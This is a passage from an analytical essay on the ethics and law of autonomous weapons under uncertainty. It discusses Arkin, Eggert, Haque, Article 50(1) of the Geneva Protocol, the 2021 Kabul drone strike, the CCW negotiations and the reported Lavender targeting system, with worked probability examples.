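As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by needlessly hitting them or damaging their property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These figures mostly reflect anger and contempt, and they don't measure how often a frightened soldier shoots someone harmless whom a robot would have spared.

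A robot that can sacrifice itself will not necessarily do so. Arkin and colleagues admit that nobody can guarantee that robot weapons will put civilian lives above their own survival, though they think an ethical one must do so. An army that has paid several million dollars for a robot has an obvious reason to let it defend itself.

The formula from the Arvada case shows how much this matters. Suppose someone walks up to a checkpoint with what looks like a rifle. If this person is an attacker and nobody shoots, the attack will destroy something as valuable as *N* innocent lives. Shooting is better when the probability of an attack is above *w*/(*w* + *N*), where *w* is the weight on killing an innocent person. The table values a robot at a hundredth of a life, which is generous.

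| What an attacker would destroy | *N* | Required probability if *w* = 3 | Required probability if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot on its own | 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| One human guard | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Five people whom a robot is guarding | 5 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A robot on its own should almost never shoot, so Arkin is right about that case. But a robot guarding five people may shoot on weaker evidence than a human guard who is alone. Arkin and his colleagues accept that a robot may defend soldiers who are under attack, and when it does, it no longer matters that the robot has no life of its own to protect. Even an attack aimed only at the robot can endanger other people. If the robot is the only thing protecting a field hospital, destroying it also endangers the patients, and *N* should include them.

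A better argument for robots is that they can risk their own safety to get information. A soldier who walks up to a stranger and asks what he is carrying may be killed. A robot can drive up, turn on a light and call out, and if the stranger is an attacker, the army loses only a robot. This helps at a checkpoint, where the robot is the nearest target. It helps less in Arvada, where a real second gunman could have fired into the square while the robot was shouting at him, and not at all in the warehouse, where Doyle is about to stab Marsh.

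### Should machines face a stricter standard than soldiers?

The law of war gives both sides the same permissions. Eggert (2022) points out in *Handle With Care* that an invading soldier may therefore lawfully kill defenders who have done nothing to lose their rights. He may also cause civilian deaths as a side effect, as long as they are not excessive in relation to the military advantage he expects, even if that advantage serves an unjust war.

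Eggert thinks there are good reasons for a law this lenient. Soldiers often can't tell whether their cause is just, or which of the people in front of them have a right not to be harmed. Some fight under duress, and others because their government lied to them. It would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives.

Eggert argues that these reasons don't apply to robots. A robot can't be innocent or culpable, and it doesn't experience a battlefield in a way that makes it hard to do the right thing. In later work, she adds that people are allowed to give their own lives some priority, so nobody is generally required to die to save five strangers. A robot has no life to prioritize. If designers copied the rules for human fighters, the robot would get permissions that exist only because humans get frightened and confused and value their own lives. Eggert therefore wants much stricter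 rules for machines. She thinks we should ask whether a robot weapon can spare people who have a moral right not to be harmed, rather than whether it can obey the law of war.

She considers the objection that a robot is only a weapon, and that the people using it may be as frightened or as badly deceived as any other soldiers. She replies that a good reason for letting people kill innocents is not automatically a good reason for letting machines do it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the reason fails for machines. A platoon under fire has the same interest in surviving whether it shoots back with rifles or switches on a robot. But the people who wrote the robot's software had months to think, and nobody was shooting at them. So human excuses may still cover whoever turned the robot on, but they hardly cover its designers.

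Eggert also treats fear and ignorance alike, but machines are free only of fear. A robot that arrives halfway through a fight is as ignorant of how it started as a person would be. If ignorance merely excuses a wrongful killing, a robot can't benefit from that excuse. But van der Vossen and Frowe think that good evidence makes Annie's shot *permissible*, and it isn't obvious why the same evidence should permit less when it comes from a machine's sensors. Eggert's argument is therefore strongest on the fact-relative view, since on an evidence-relative view it removes only the allowances for fear and self-preference.

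Heller lists Eggert among critics who think only beings that can suffer psychologically may kill, and replies that few soldiers contemplate the meaning of death in a firefight. The reply misses Eggert's point, which is about how much the rules should allow.

Her argument supports holding a machine to a stricter standard than a soldier who fears for his life. It gives much less reason to hold the machine to a stricter standard than a calm bystander who could safely intervene, since the bystander isn't protecting himself either. A designer who sets a stricter standard than the bystander's will have to accept more deaths among the people who needed help.

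In the warehouse case with *w* at 3, the machine should shoot Doyle only if the chance that she is the attacker is above 75%. If the designer raised this threshold to 95% because a machine is doing the shooting, the machine would never fire in a hundred such fights where the chance is 90%, and about ninety innocent people in Marsh's position would die. If it fired each time, it would kill about ten innocent people in Doyle's position. One can defend the 95% threshold only by holding that it is as bad for a machine to kill one innocent person as to let nineteen die.

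Eggert argues that killing by machine is bad in a special way because we owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions only to agents who can want to do the right thing. But this seems to be a reason against arming the machine at all. It doesn't settle where a designer should set the threshold once someone has decided to arm it.

### Can a machine violate a right?

Suppose the machine shoots Doyle and she turns out to be the watchman. She had a right not to be killed, but on the usual view a right corresponds to a duty that somebody else has, and a machine has no duties. Eggert, in the same later work, calls this problem *Agency Without Duties*. The machine selects a victim with a good deal of independence, as a person might, yet it can't breach a duty by killing her. One could say that the people who built it or switched it on breached theirs. That is more plausible if they were careless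 than if the machine acted so independently that no human failing explains the death.

She examines three responses and finds none satisfactory. On the *Bad Luck Approach*, being shot by the machine is morally like being struck by lightning. This can't be right if Doyle had done nothing to make herself liable, because her family would seem to have a serious complaint and a claim to compensation.

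The *Thomsonian Approach* borrows one of the most criticized parts of Thomson's theory, the view that a right can be violated even when no moral agent is responsible. On this view, Doyle's family would have a claim. Eggert doubts the approach because, as the familiar example of a falling boulder suggests, only responsible agents seem to be subject to moral constraints.

The *Moral Room Approach* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Designers could likewise give a machine a moral rulebook, so that it acted as though it had duties. Eggert objects that such a machine wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it couldn't recognize a moral consideration as such or care about getting the decision right.

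Arkin's governor, with its lists of prohibitions and obligations, is more or less a moral room. Doyle might well prefer it to a sincere human guard with a poor grasp of the rules. But it doesn't solve the original problem, because acting as though it had a duty doesn't give the governor a duty it could breach.

The duties of the people behind the machine can explain more than Eggert allows. A man who rigs a shotgun to fire when someone opens his shed door wrongs whoever it kills, although he isn't there and the shotgun has no duties. A guard machine is less predictable than a rigged shotgun, but the people who release it know that. If they took every reasonable precaution and it killed Doyle anyway, whether they violated her right depends on how we settle the old dispute about mistaken defenders, with the designers in Annie's place.

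Self-defense is easier to justify when a machine replaces Annie. Vince could save himself only by shooting a woman who was doing her best. If a machine is about to shoot Doyle and she is innocent, she may wreck it, because a machine has no right not to be destroyed.

### Frightened people, careful designers

Heller mainly argues that critics compare robot weapons with an ideal soldier who, unlike real soldiers, sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. In one study he cites, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to mistake harmless objects in other people's hands for guns.

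The most relevant experiments are by Joshua Correll and colleagues, who showed participants brief glimpses of Black and white men holding either guns or everyday objects. Participants had to decide quickly whether to shoot, and they mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Race didn't affect how well they could tell a gun from a phone, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man, a difference nobody would openly program into a machine.

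Heller also discusses a case from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He thinks software could often tell that the guns were toys, and might understand what the mother was shouting when a foreign soldier couldn't. Writing in 2023, he conceded that if the guns looked real and her words didn't help, a person would be better at seeing that the children were playing. But he argues that a terrified recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and has recently seen a friend die may well shoot the children. In discussing fake surrenders, Heller adds that a machine would almost certainly wait longer than a soldier before firing because it has no instinct for self-preservation, though its designers decide how long.

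Marta Bo, replying in the same journal, rejects the comparison between humans and machines. An accuracy rate describes how a system did on a particular sample of data, and war keeps producing conditions that weren't in the sample. We also lack good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify people, so we have no human error rate to compare with the machine's. This is a reason to doubt Heller's confidence, and equally to doubt anyone who is sure that machines would do worse. Laboratory studies show that people make certain kinds of mistakes, but they don't measure how many people die from those mistakes in battle.

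Bo also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate. People choose and label the data from which a system learns, and operators then act on its output. Heller thinks that designers will make fewer mistakes than soldiers because designers decide in advance, with time to think. That is probably true, but a designer's mistake, unlike most soldiers' mistakes, goes into every copy of the machine.

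Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have compared the errors of robot weapons with engineering tolerances. Nobody can build a bridge that is certain not to collapse, so we allow bridges whose risk of collapse is low enough. A similar standard for weapons might permit a robot if it exposed innocent people to less risk than soldiers would. Bo observes that states haven't agreed on a tolerable error rate, but they could in principle choose one.

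Unlike a weapon, a bridge usually benefits the people it puts at risk. The average risk can also fall while some people unfairly face more of it. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly kill ten of every thousand innocent people they stop, and everyone faces the same 1% risk. A robot would kill only six, but five of these would be among the two hundred who carry long farm tools, which its software tends to mistake for rifles. Deaths would fall by 40%, but the risk to people with farm tools would rise from 1% to 2.5%. They could reasonably object that they are being put in more danger to make everyone else safer. An acceptable tolerance would have to limit the risk to each group as well as the total.

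### Whose evidence counts?

In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger jet and killed all 290 people on board. The captain suspected the approaching aircraft was hostile. According to Heller, the ship's combat system showed it climbing, but the crew ignored this and thought it was descending. The crew's beliefs made the plane look like an attacker, but the case for shooting was much weaker given the ship's instrument readings.

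With an autonomous weapon, the evidence is even more scattered. In the warehouse example, with the threshold still at 75%, the machine's software might give a 96% chance that Doyle is the attacker. A remote operator has just received a text from the watchman's phone saying "I've got a burglar on the floor." This message is four times as likely if Doyle, who is on top, is the watchman. The designers know from testing that when the software reports 96% in dim light, it is right only 70% of the time.

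To combine the evidence, we convert each probability to odds and divide by four for the text message. The software's 96% is odds of 24 to 1, which the message reduces to 6 to 1, or 86%. The designers' 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which the message reduces to 7 to 12, or 37%. (This assumes that the message and the video are independent once we know who Doyle is.)

| Evidence that counts | Chance that Doyle is the attacker | Evidence-relative verdict on shooting |
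|---|---|---|
| The software's figure | 96% | Permitted |
| The software's figure and the operator's message | 86% | Permitted |
| The software's figure, corrected by the test results | 70% | Wrong |
| All of it | 37% | Wrong |

The extra evidence could also have favored shooting. If tests had shown that the software was too cautious in dim light, a machine that relied on its own figure might have let Marsh die.

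The first row is the easiest to reject. Like a witness's word, the software's figure is only as reliable as its record, so on its own it is closer to a belief than to evidence. The designers' test results therefore have to count, and it makes sense to build them into the machine so that it reports 70% in dim light. If nobody has tested it in dim light, its 96% is very weak evidence.

The operator's message is harder, because it may arrive too late or the operator may not pass it on. Heller describes a well-documented tendency for people to defer to automated systems even when they have contrary information, a tendency that gets worse as the systems become more reliable. An operator who has seen the machine get a thousand cases right may assume the text message is out of date.

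For van der Vossen, the choice of defender would affect Doyle's rights as well as the verdict on the shot. If the machine is the defender, her liability might depend on the 96%. If the operator and designers are the defenders, she may not be liable at all. A company could then take away people's rights against its machines by withholding its test results from the programmers, which is absurd.

Arkin and colleagues suggest a better approach when they say that responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded a robot, since they controlled its beliefs. If they are responsible for what it believes, it seems fair to judge the shot by the evidence they had between them and any they could have found and passed on in time. That would include the text message if the operator had ten seconds to press a button, and whatever the designers would have learned from a test in dim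 light that they skipped to save money. It wouldn't include the knowledge of a neighbor who recognizes Doyle but can't contact the company, so that knowledge doesn't make the shot wrong in the evidence-relative sense.

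## When in doubt, treat the person as a civilian: the rule in the law of war

Soldiers, like the warehouse machine, often don't know who is in front of them, and the law of war gives them a default. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines civilians in Article 50(1) as everyone outside the armed forces and certain related groups. It adds that "in case of doubt" a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) has a similar rule for things civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. Because Article 51 forbids attacks aimed at civilians, a soldier who is unsure whether a stranger is a civilian may not shoot him unless the stranger takes part in the fighting.

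### How much doubt?

The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian. If any doubt were enough, they could hardly ever shoot anyone who wasn't in uniform. They would be like the absolutist who won't shoot the skier while there is any chance that he is innocent.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. In 2003, when trying General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, said in 2009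 guidance that the necessary certainty depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to either side.

Suppose a soldier is 70% sure that a man on a roof is a fighter. A 30% chance that he is a civilian seems substantial, so the British test seems to forbid the shot, unless the man may be about to fire on the soldier's platoon. The Galić test depends on whether 70% is enough for a reasonable belief, and lawyers could disagree about that. Under the ICRC's approach, the answer could change if the soldier had another minute to look.

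The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and for years its military rejected the presumption. The 2015 and 2016 editions of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* said that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Commanders could not attack on mere speculation, but in doubtful cases they could act in good faith on the information they had. The Manual rejected the presumption because it might demand more certainty than is possible in war and might encourage the enemy to hide among civilians.

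The department reversed its position in July 2023. The revised Manual tells anyone planning, authorizing or carrying out an attack to presume that people and objects are protected, unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

This matters most when there is little evidence either way. Under the old text, an officer who knew almost nothing about the man on the roof had to avoid speculation, but he didn't have to assume the man was a civilian. Under the new text, he starts from that assumption and needs information that points the other way to overcome it. But the Manual gives no percentage, and "indicates" could mean anything from slightly more likely than not to practically certain. Two officers could disagree about whether a 70% chance that the man is not a civilian is enough.

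### Status and conduct, not blame

The legal question is whether a person belongs to an armed force, or is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, for example by laying a mine or calling in mortar fire. Unlike the question philosophers ask about Doyle, it doesn't concern whether the person is to blame, or whether his side should be fighting at all.

| Person | Blameworthy? | May the enemy attack him? |
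|---|---|---|
| A conscript asleep in barracks, whose government lied to him about the war | No | Yes |
| A newspaper owner who knowingly campaigned for an unjust invasion | Yes | No |
| A civilian planting a bomb because fighters have threatened his children | Probably not | Yes, while he is doing it |
| A soldier who has murdered prisoners and now clearly surrenders | Yes | No |

The legal rule doesn't match any of the four accounts of liability. The law lets an invader kill a conscript defending his own country against an unjust attack, but even Thomson's account, which requires no fault, wouldn't. The law is meant to be usable by both sides, and each usually thinks the other is in the wrong.

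Status is also easier to observe than guilt. A machine can see a uniform from a distance, but it would need to know a lot about the conscript to decide whether he was to blame for being there. This advantage disappears when fighters dress like civilians, which is also when Article 50(1) matters most.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the Texas National Security Review in December 2025, describes how, when there is doubt, the law often requires soldiers to hold their fire until the person does something violent that amounts to direct participation in hostilities. Waiting for conduct resolves much of the doubt and seems fairer than relying on statistics about young men in the area. But it may let the other side attack first, which is especially dangerous if the person is a suicide bomber.

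Blame can also matter when a civilian fights back. According to the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian who uses force only to defend himself or others against an unlawful attack is not taking part in hostilities. Suppose a machine detects a man in ordinary clothes firing at soldiers. If the soldiers are looting his house and about to kill his family, he keeps his protection from attack. The machine therefore needs information about how the fight began, as in the warehouse case.

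### The general who burned northern Norway

In October 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general, was retreating through Finnmark in northern Norway. He believed that Soviet forces were close behind, so he ordered his men to evacuate the population and burn the houses. The pursuit he feared never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals in *United States v. List*, usually called the Hostages Case, and acquitted him on this charge in 1948. The judges thought that, looking back, the destruction might not have been necessary. But they judged him by the situation as it appeared to him, and found that he could honestly have concluded that it was. (They convicted him of other crimes.)

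Although the case concerned houses, lawyers now apply the same standard to decisions about killing. The standard is not purely fact-relative, because a commander who turns out to be wrong has not necessarily broken the law. The tribunal's reference to honest judgment sounds belief-relative, like the English rule that protected Gladstone Williams, but the modern version is stricter and evidence-relative. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that attackers must make reasonable, good-faith assessments based on the information they have or reasonably should have.

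The phrase "reasonably should have" makes an attacker's duty depend partly on what the attacker can see. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an infantryman clearing a trench must notice that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but the law doesn't demand this of a pilot strafing the same trench, who can't see it. That is fair to the pilot, but if the standard covered only what the attacker could see, an army could lower its obligations by fighting from further away or buying cheaper cameras. Article 57 of the Protocol limits this by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. For a machine, much of what is feasible depends on decisions designers make years earlier, including which sensors to install.

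Such a verdict also settles only whether the commander broke the law, not whether he wronged the victim, so people on either side of the dispute about Annie and Vince could accept the Rendulic standard.

### Haque's floor

In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, proposes a standard for how sure soldiers must be that a person is a lawful target before they attack. He returns to the subject in his book *Law and Morality at War* (2017). Haque rejects simply balancing the expected harms, because this would let soldiers kill people who are probably civilians whenever enough was at stake. He argues that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, however high the stakes. How much more certainty they need depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the danger of holding fire. He also argues that soldiers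 must accept some extra risk to themselves to spare civilians.

Haque thus combines a version of the threshold view with the weighing of risks. In Arvada, with *w* at 3 and ten lives at stake, the formula allowed Brownlow to shoot even if there was only a 23% chance that Hurley was a second gunman. Haque's floor would forbid that shot, because nobody can reasonably believe something that is probably false.

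The obvious objection to the floor is that innocent people may die because of it. Suppose a man walks toward a queue of twenty people at a checkpoint, and there is a 40% chance that he is carrying a bomb that will kill them all. He doesn't respond to shouts, and only shooting him would stop him in time. Waiting would lead to 0.4 × 20 = 8 deaths on average. Shooting carries a 60% chance of killing an innocent man, which counts as 0.6 × 10 = 6 deaths if killing one innocent person is as bad as letting ten die. Waiting is therefore worse even with that weighting, and someone in the queue could fairly ask why a rule meant to protect civilians should require it.

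A philosopher might permit the shot as the lesser evil without claiming that the man is liable, but the law forbids deliberately attacking a civilian even to save twenty others. Haque's floor fits the law better than the formula does, but that doesn't make it morally right in this case.

I think the best defense of the floor is that the soldier who estimates a 40% chance of a bomb also has to estimate how many people it would kill, usually while frightened and in a hurry. If high stakes could justify shooting on weak evidence, every exaggerated warning would lower the standard of evidence. This was a real concern in Kabul in August 2021, when American forces were expecting another bomb.

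### The white Toyota in Kabul

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of the Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. Three days later, the American military was watching for a second attack by the group. It had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

That morning, drone operators saw a white Corolla at a place they associated with the group, and followed it for about eight hours. The driver made several stops, picked up and dropped off other men, and helped load objects into the car. The people watching thought he was preparing for an attack. When he parked in a courtyard near the airport late that afternoon, they fired a missile, believing no civilians were there.

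The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization. He had been doing errands and driving colleagues, and a *New York Times* investigation found that the objects were probably containers of water for his family. The missile killed him and nine members of his extended family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". On September 17, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said it had been a tragic mistake and that the dead were unlikely to have had any connection with the Islamic State.

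Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported on the strike in November. He found that the team had followed the wrong Corolla, and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though he said a viewer could easily miss it. He concluded that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war, and called the strike an honest mistake. In December the Defense Department decided not to punish anyone.

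Confirmation bias is especially dangerous here because it makes one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose the team began with a 10% chance that this was the right car, then saw four things that each seemed twice as likely if the driver was a bomber. If these were independent, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a 64% chance. But if an aid worker on his rounds was just as likely to do all four, the chance should have stayed at 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how a team can grow more confident over eight hours of watching without gaining any more evidence.

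High stakes also lower the required probability. If a real bomb would have killed fifty people, and *w* is 3, the formula allows a strike on a lone driver at a probability of only 3/53, or about 6%. Add nine innocent bystanders, each counting the same as an innocent driver, and the required probability rises to 30/53, or about 57%. So the child on the video, besides raising the question of collateral damage, should have made everyone ask for better evidence about Ahmadi or wait until the car was somewhere else.

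Said's conclusion may seem strange, since a belief caused by confirmation bias hardly looks reasonable. Van der Vossen himself says that Annie would violate Vince's rights if a cognitive bias made her think he was a murderer. By that reasoning, Ahmadi kept his rights even under the theory least favorable to him. Said could reply that the mistake was spread over many people, and that an officer who authorizes a strike may reasonably trust what the analysts tell him, even if they have talked each other into believing it.

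That may be a good reason not to punish the officer. It is less convincing as a judgment of the strike, because an organization can then resolve doubt badly without anyone in it having acted unlawfully. Said recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the team's conclusions, who could at least argue for the presumption of civilian status. The Defense Department also offered the family condolence payments, but as a gesture rather than a legal obligation.

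### Does the machine doubt, or the commander?

Article 50(1) seems to be written for a soldier who is looking at a particular person and is unsure whether he is a civilian. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may never see its targets. Trumbull points out that the commander often won't know which object the weapon will strike, or where and when, but still has the legal duties because a machine can't have any.

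Trumbull imagines a drone that circles an area and dives into enemy armored vehicles. In tests it recognizes 99% of them, but it also mistakes 10% of school buses for armored vehicles. He thinks a commander could still use it lawfully in some settings. For example, the commander could launch it at night, when the buses are empty, keep it 500 feet from the schools where they are parked, and give it a smaller warhead.

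The amount of doubt about a strike depends on what else is in the area. The table assumes that the drones examine every vehicle once and attack whatever they classify as armored. In the last row, the restrictions keep the drones away from 95 of the 100 buses.

| Vehicles in the area | Armored vehicles struck | Buses struck | Share of strikes that hit a bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 armored, 10 buses | 19.8 | 1 | 5% |
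| 2 armored, 100 buses | 2.0 | 10 | 83% |
| 2 armored, 100 buses, with restrictions | 2.0 | 0.5 | 20% |

The same software can produce a strike that is almost certainly lawful or one that is probably a mistake. The restrictions help enormously, but in the last row one strike in five still hits a bus. Launching at night answers the worry about excessive civilian deaths, because anyone is unlikely to be on board, but it doesn't remove the doubt about whether the target is a military vehicle. No similar precaution is available when the weapon looks for people, because a person it misidentifies is always there when it fires.

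*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes a more permissive view. It argues that the rules restrict attacks, not weapons, and that only the human who launches a machine makes an attack. It treats whatever the machine does afterward as a process, like the flight of a shell. In its main example, an enemy headquarters in a city contains soldiers and between five and ten civilians, and the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five civilians, whom it would shoot after mistaking, for example, a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The article concludes that using the drone is lawful and that using the bomb instead would be illegal.

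It is hard to dispute that the drone is better than the bomb, but the argument leaves Article 50(1) with almost no effect. If a soldier went through the building and shot a cleaner because her mop might have been a rifle, we would ask whether he had resolved his doubt reasonably. Under this argument, if the drone shoots her for the same reason, her death counts as a side effect of attacking the building. An army could then avoid the presumption of civilian status by making its decisions earlier and leaving the doubtful cases to software.

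The drone in the example finds all the soldiers by recognizing combat dress, which it does very reliably. Its less reliable weapon recognition therefore only leads it to kill cleaners and secretaries as well. If the commander can switch off weapon recognition, the duty to take feasible precautions surely requires him to do so. In effect, he would be applying the doubt rule in advance, by telling the machine to treat anyone out of uniform as a civilian.

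This suggests a sensible way to apply Article 50(1) to machines. The commander has to ask what the weapon will do with people it can't classify, and may launch it only if it is set to treat them as he would have to treat them himself. He knows that cleaners will be there, even if he can't know about each one. The same question arises when software draws up a list of suspected fighters and humans carry out the attacks.

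In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. It counts wounded and surrendering soldiers among those at risk. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Such targets stay military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

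*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that machines can already recognize uniforms and raised hands, and that the law requires a surrendering soldier to express his intention clearly. This reply is fair for wars between uniformed armies. For a city where civilians also carry guns, the paper itself advises waiting until a person directly participates in hostilities, and a machine that waited would have spared Ahmadi.

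### What states have agreed

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. A group of government experts drafted possible rules, but the December 18, 2025, version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no rule on how certain an identification must be or what a machine should do with someone it can't identify. It forbids attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and applies the law of war to those weapons in full, so Article 50(1) would still bind the states that have accepted it. It also forbids using such weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and includes a call for states to reduce people's tendency to trust machines too much.

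That draft would have restricted the weapons to military objects. The ICRC says the restriction was gone by July 2026. The experts adopted their final report on September 4, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair lists the report's topics, including human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but doesn't mention doubt. Russia argued at the same meeting that existing law was enough and that states should decide for themselves how to control their weapons.

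The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Løvold (2026), who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and early on Saturday the delegates replaced it with "elaborate". They also removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The talks will continue for two more years without a commitment to binding rules, and any one country can still block the result, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

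## Lavender: a list of suspected fighters made by machine

The Geneva talks concern weapons that choose their own targets. Software can also choose people for humans to attack, and Israeli intelligence officers say this happened in Gaza in late 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, reports six anonymous officers' accounts of a program of that name. The military denies most of what they said.

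### What the officers described

By their account, the software learned from data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looked for those members' characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, then gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

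People whose rating passed a threshold became potential targets. At its peak, the software's list had about 37,000 people on it, most of them supposedly junior militants. None of the officers says how many of them the air force attacked.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred listed people by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. From then on, officers were to treat a listing almost as an order, without examining the raw intelligence behind it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior militant, just to make sure the target was a man. Because the armed wings have no women, this check could reveal women listed by mistake, but not men.

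Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. Officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that sometimes the man wasn't home.

Lavender is known to have wrongly flagged police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. The most common mistake, according to one officer, happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

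The officers disagree about how long this went on. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said the tracking programs did not include everyone on Lavender's list until some weeks into the war.

### What the military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the story in a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denied that Lavender is a list of confirmed targets, and that the IDF uses any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist.

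The IDF (2024) later published a fuller description, updated on October 19, 2026. According to this description, a human analyst must identify each target and may not rely on Lavender alone. An authorized intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to attack, after weighing that strike's military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF maintains that its tools reduce errors by helping analysts find relevant intelligence.

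The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, and that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house. Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, that officers in the film said the phrase "daddy's home", picked up on a child's hacked phone, was enough to trigger a strike.

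The IDF replied that nobody can verify who these people are or whether they ever served. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official also said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees worked only in the first. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) lists the IDF's rebuttals, including its statement that its binding directives never gave automatic approval for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

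The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be telling the truth on some points if the army didn't follow its own rules. But they contradict each other on whether the military uses software to rate people, and some evidence supports the officers. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that humans make the final decisions. The NZ Herald has also reported that Lavender uses a percentage score.

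The 20-second checks and the 90% figure have less support. The Guardian also ran the story, but it used the same six testimonies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*.

Later reporting has not settled how often the list was wrong. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that by May 2025 Israeli intelligence believed it had killed some 8,900 militants, which would mean that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. But that percentage counts everyone killed, including people near a correctly identified militant. If an army with a perfect list killed each militant at home along with five civilian relatives, five out of six of the dead, or 83%, would still be civilians.

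### Bayes' rule

Suppose an army builds a classifier for a territory with one million adults, 3% of whom are fighters. The classifier catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the other adults. Even at that accuracy, more than a quarter of the people it flags are not fighters.

The classifier flags 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters and 9,700 of the 970,000 other adults, so the list has 36,700 names. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of non-fighters, but they make up 26% of the list because there are 32 times as many non-fighters as fighters.

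*Bayes' rule*, which takes its name from an eighteenth-century English clergyman, gives the general formula:

P(fighter | flagged) = P(flagged | fighter) × P(fighter) ÷ P(flagged)

The vertical bar means "given that". In the example, the probability that a listed person is a fighter is 0.9 × 0.03 ÷ 0.0367, or about 74%. Odds are often easier to work with, as in the case of the watchman's text message. Before the classifier runs, the odds that someone is a fighter are 3 to 97. A fighter is 90 times as likely as a non-fighter to be on the list (90% against 1%), so being listed raises the odds to 270 to 97, which is again a probability of about 74%.

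The example is similar in size to the reported list of 37,000, but its rates are invented, so we can't use it to work out how many people on the real list were fighters.

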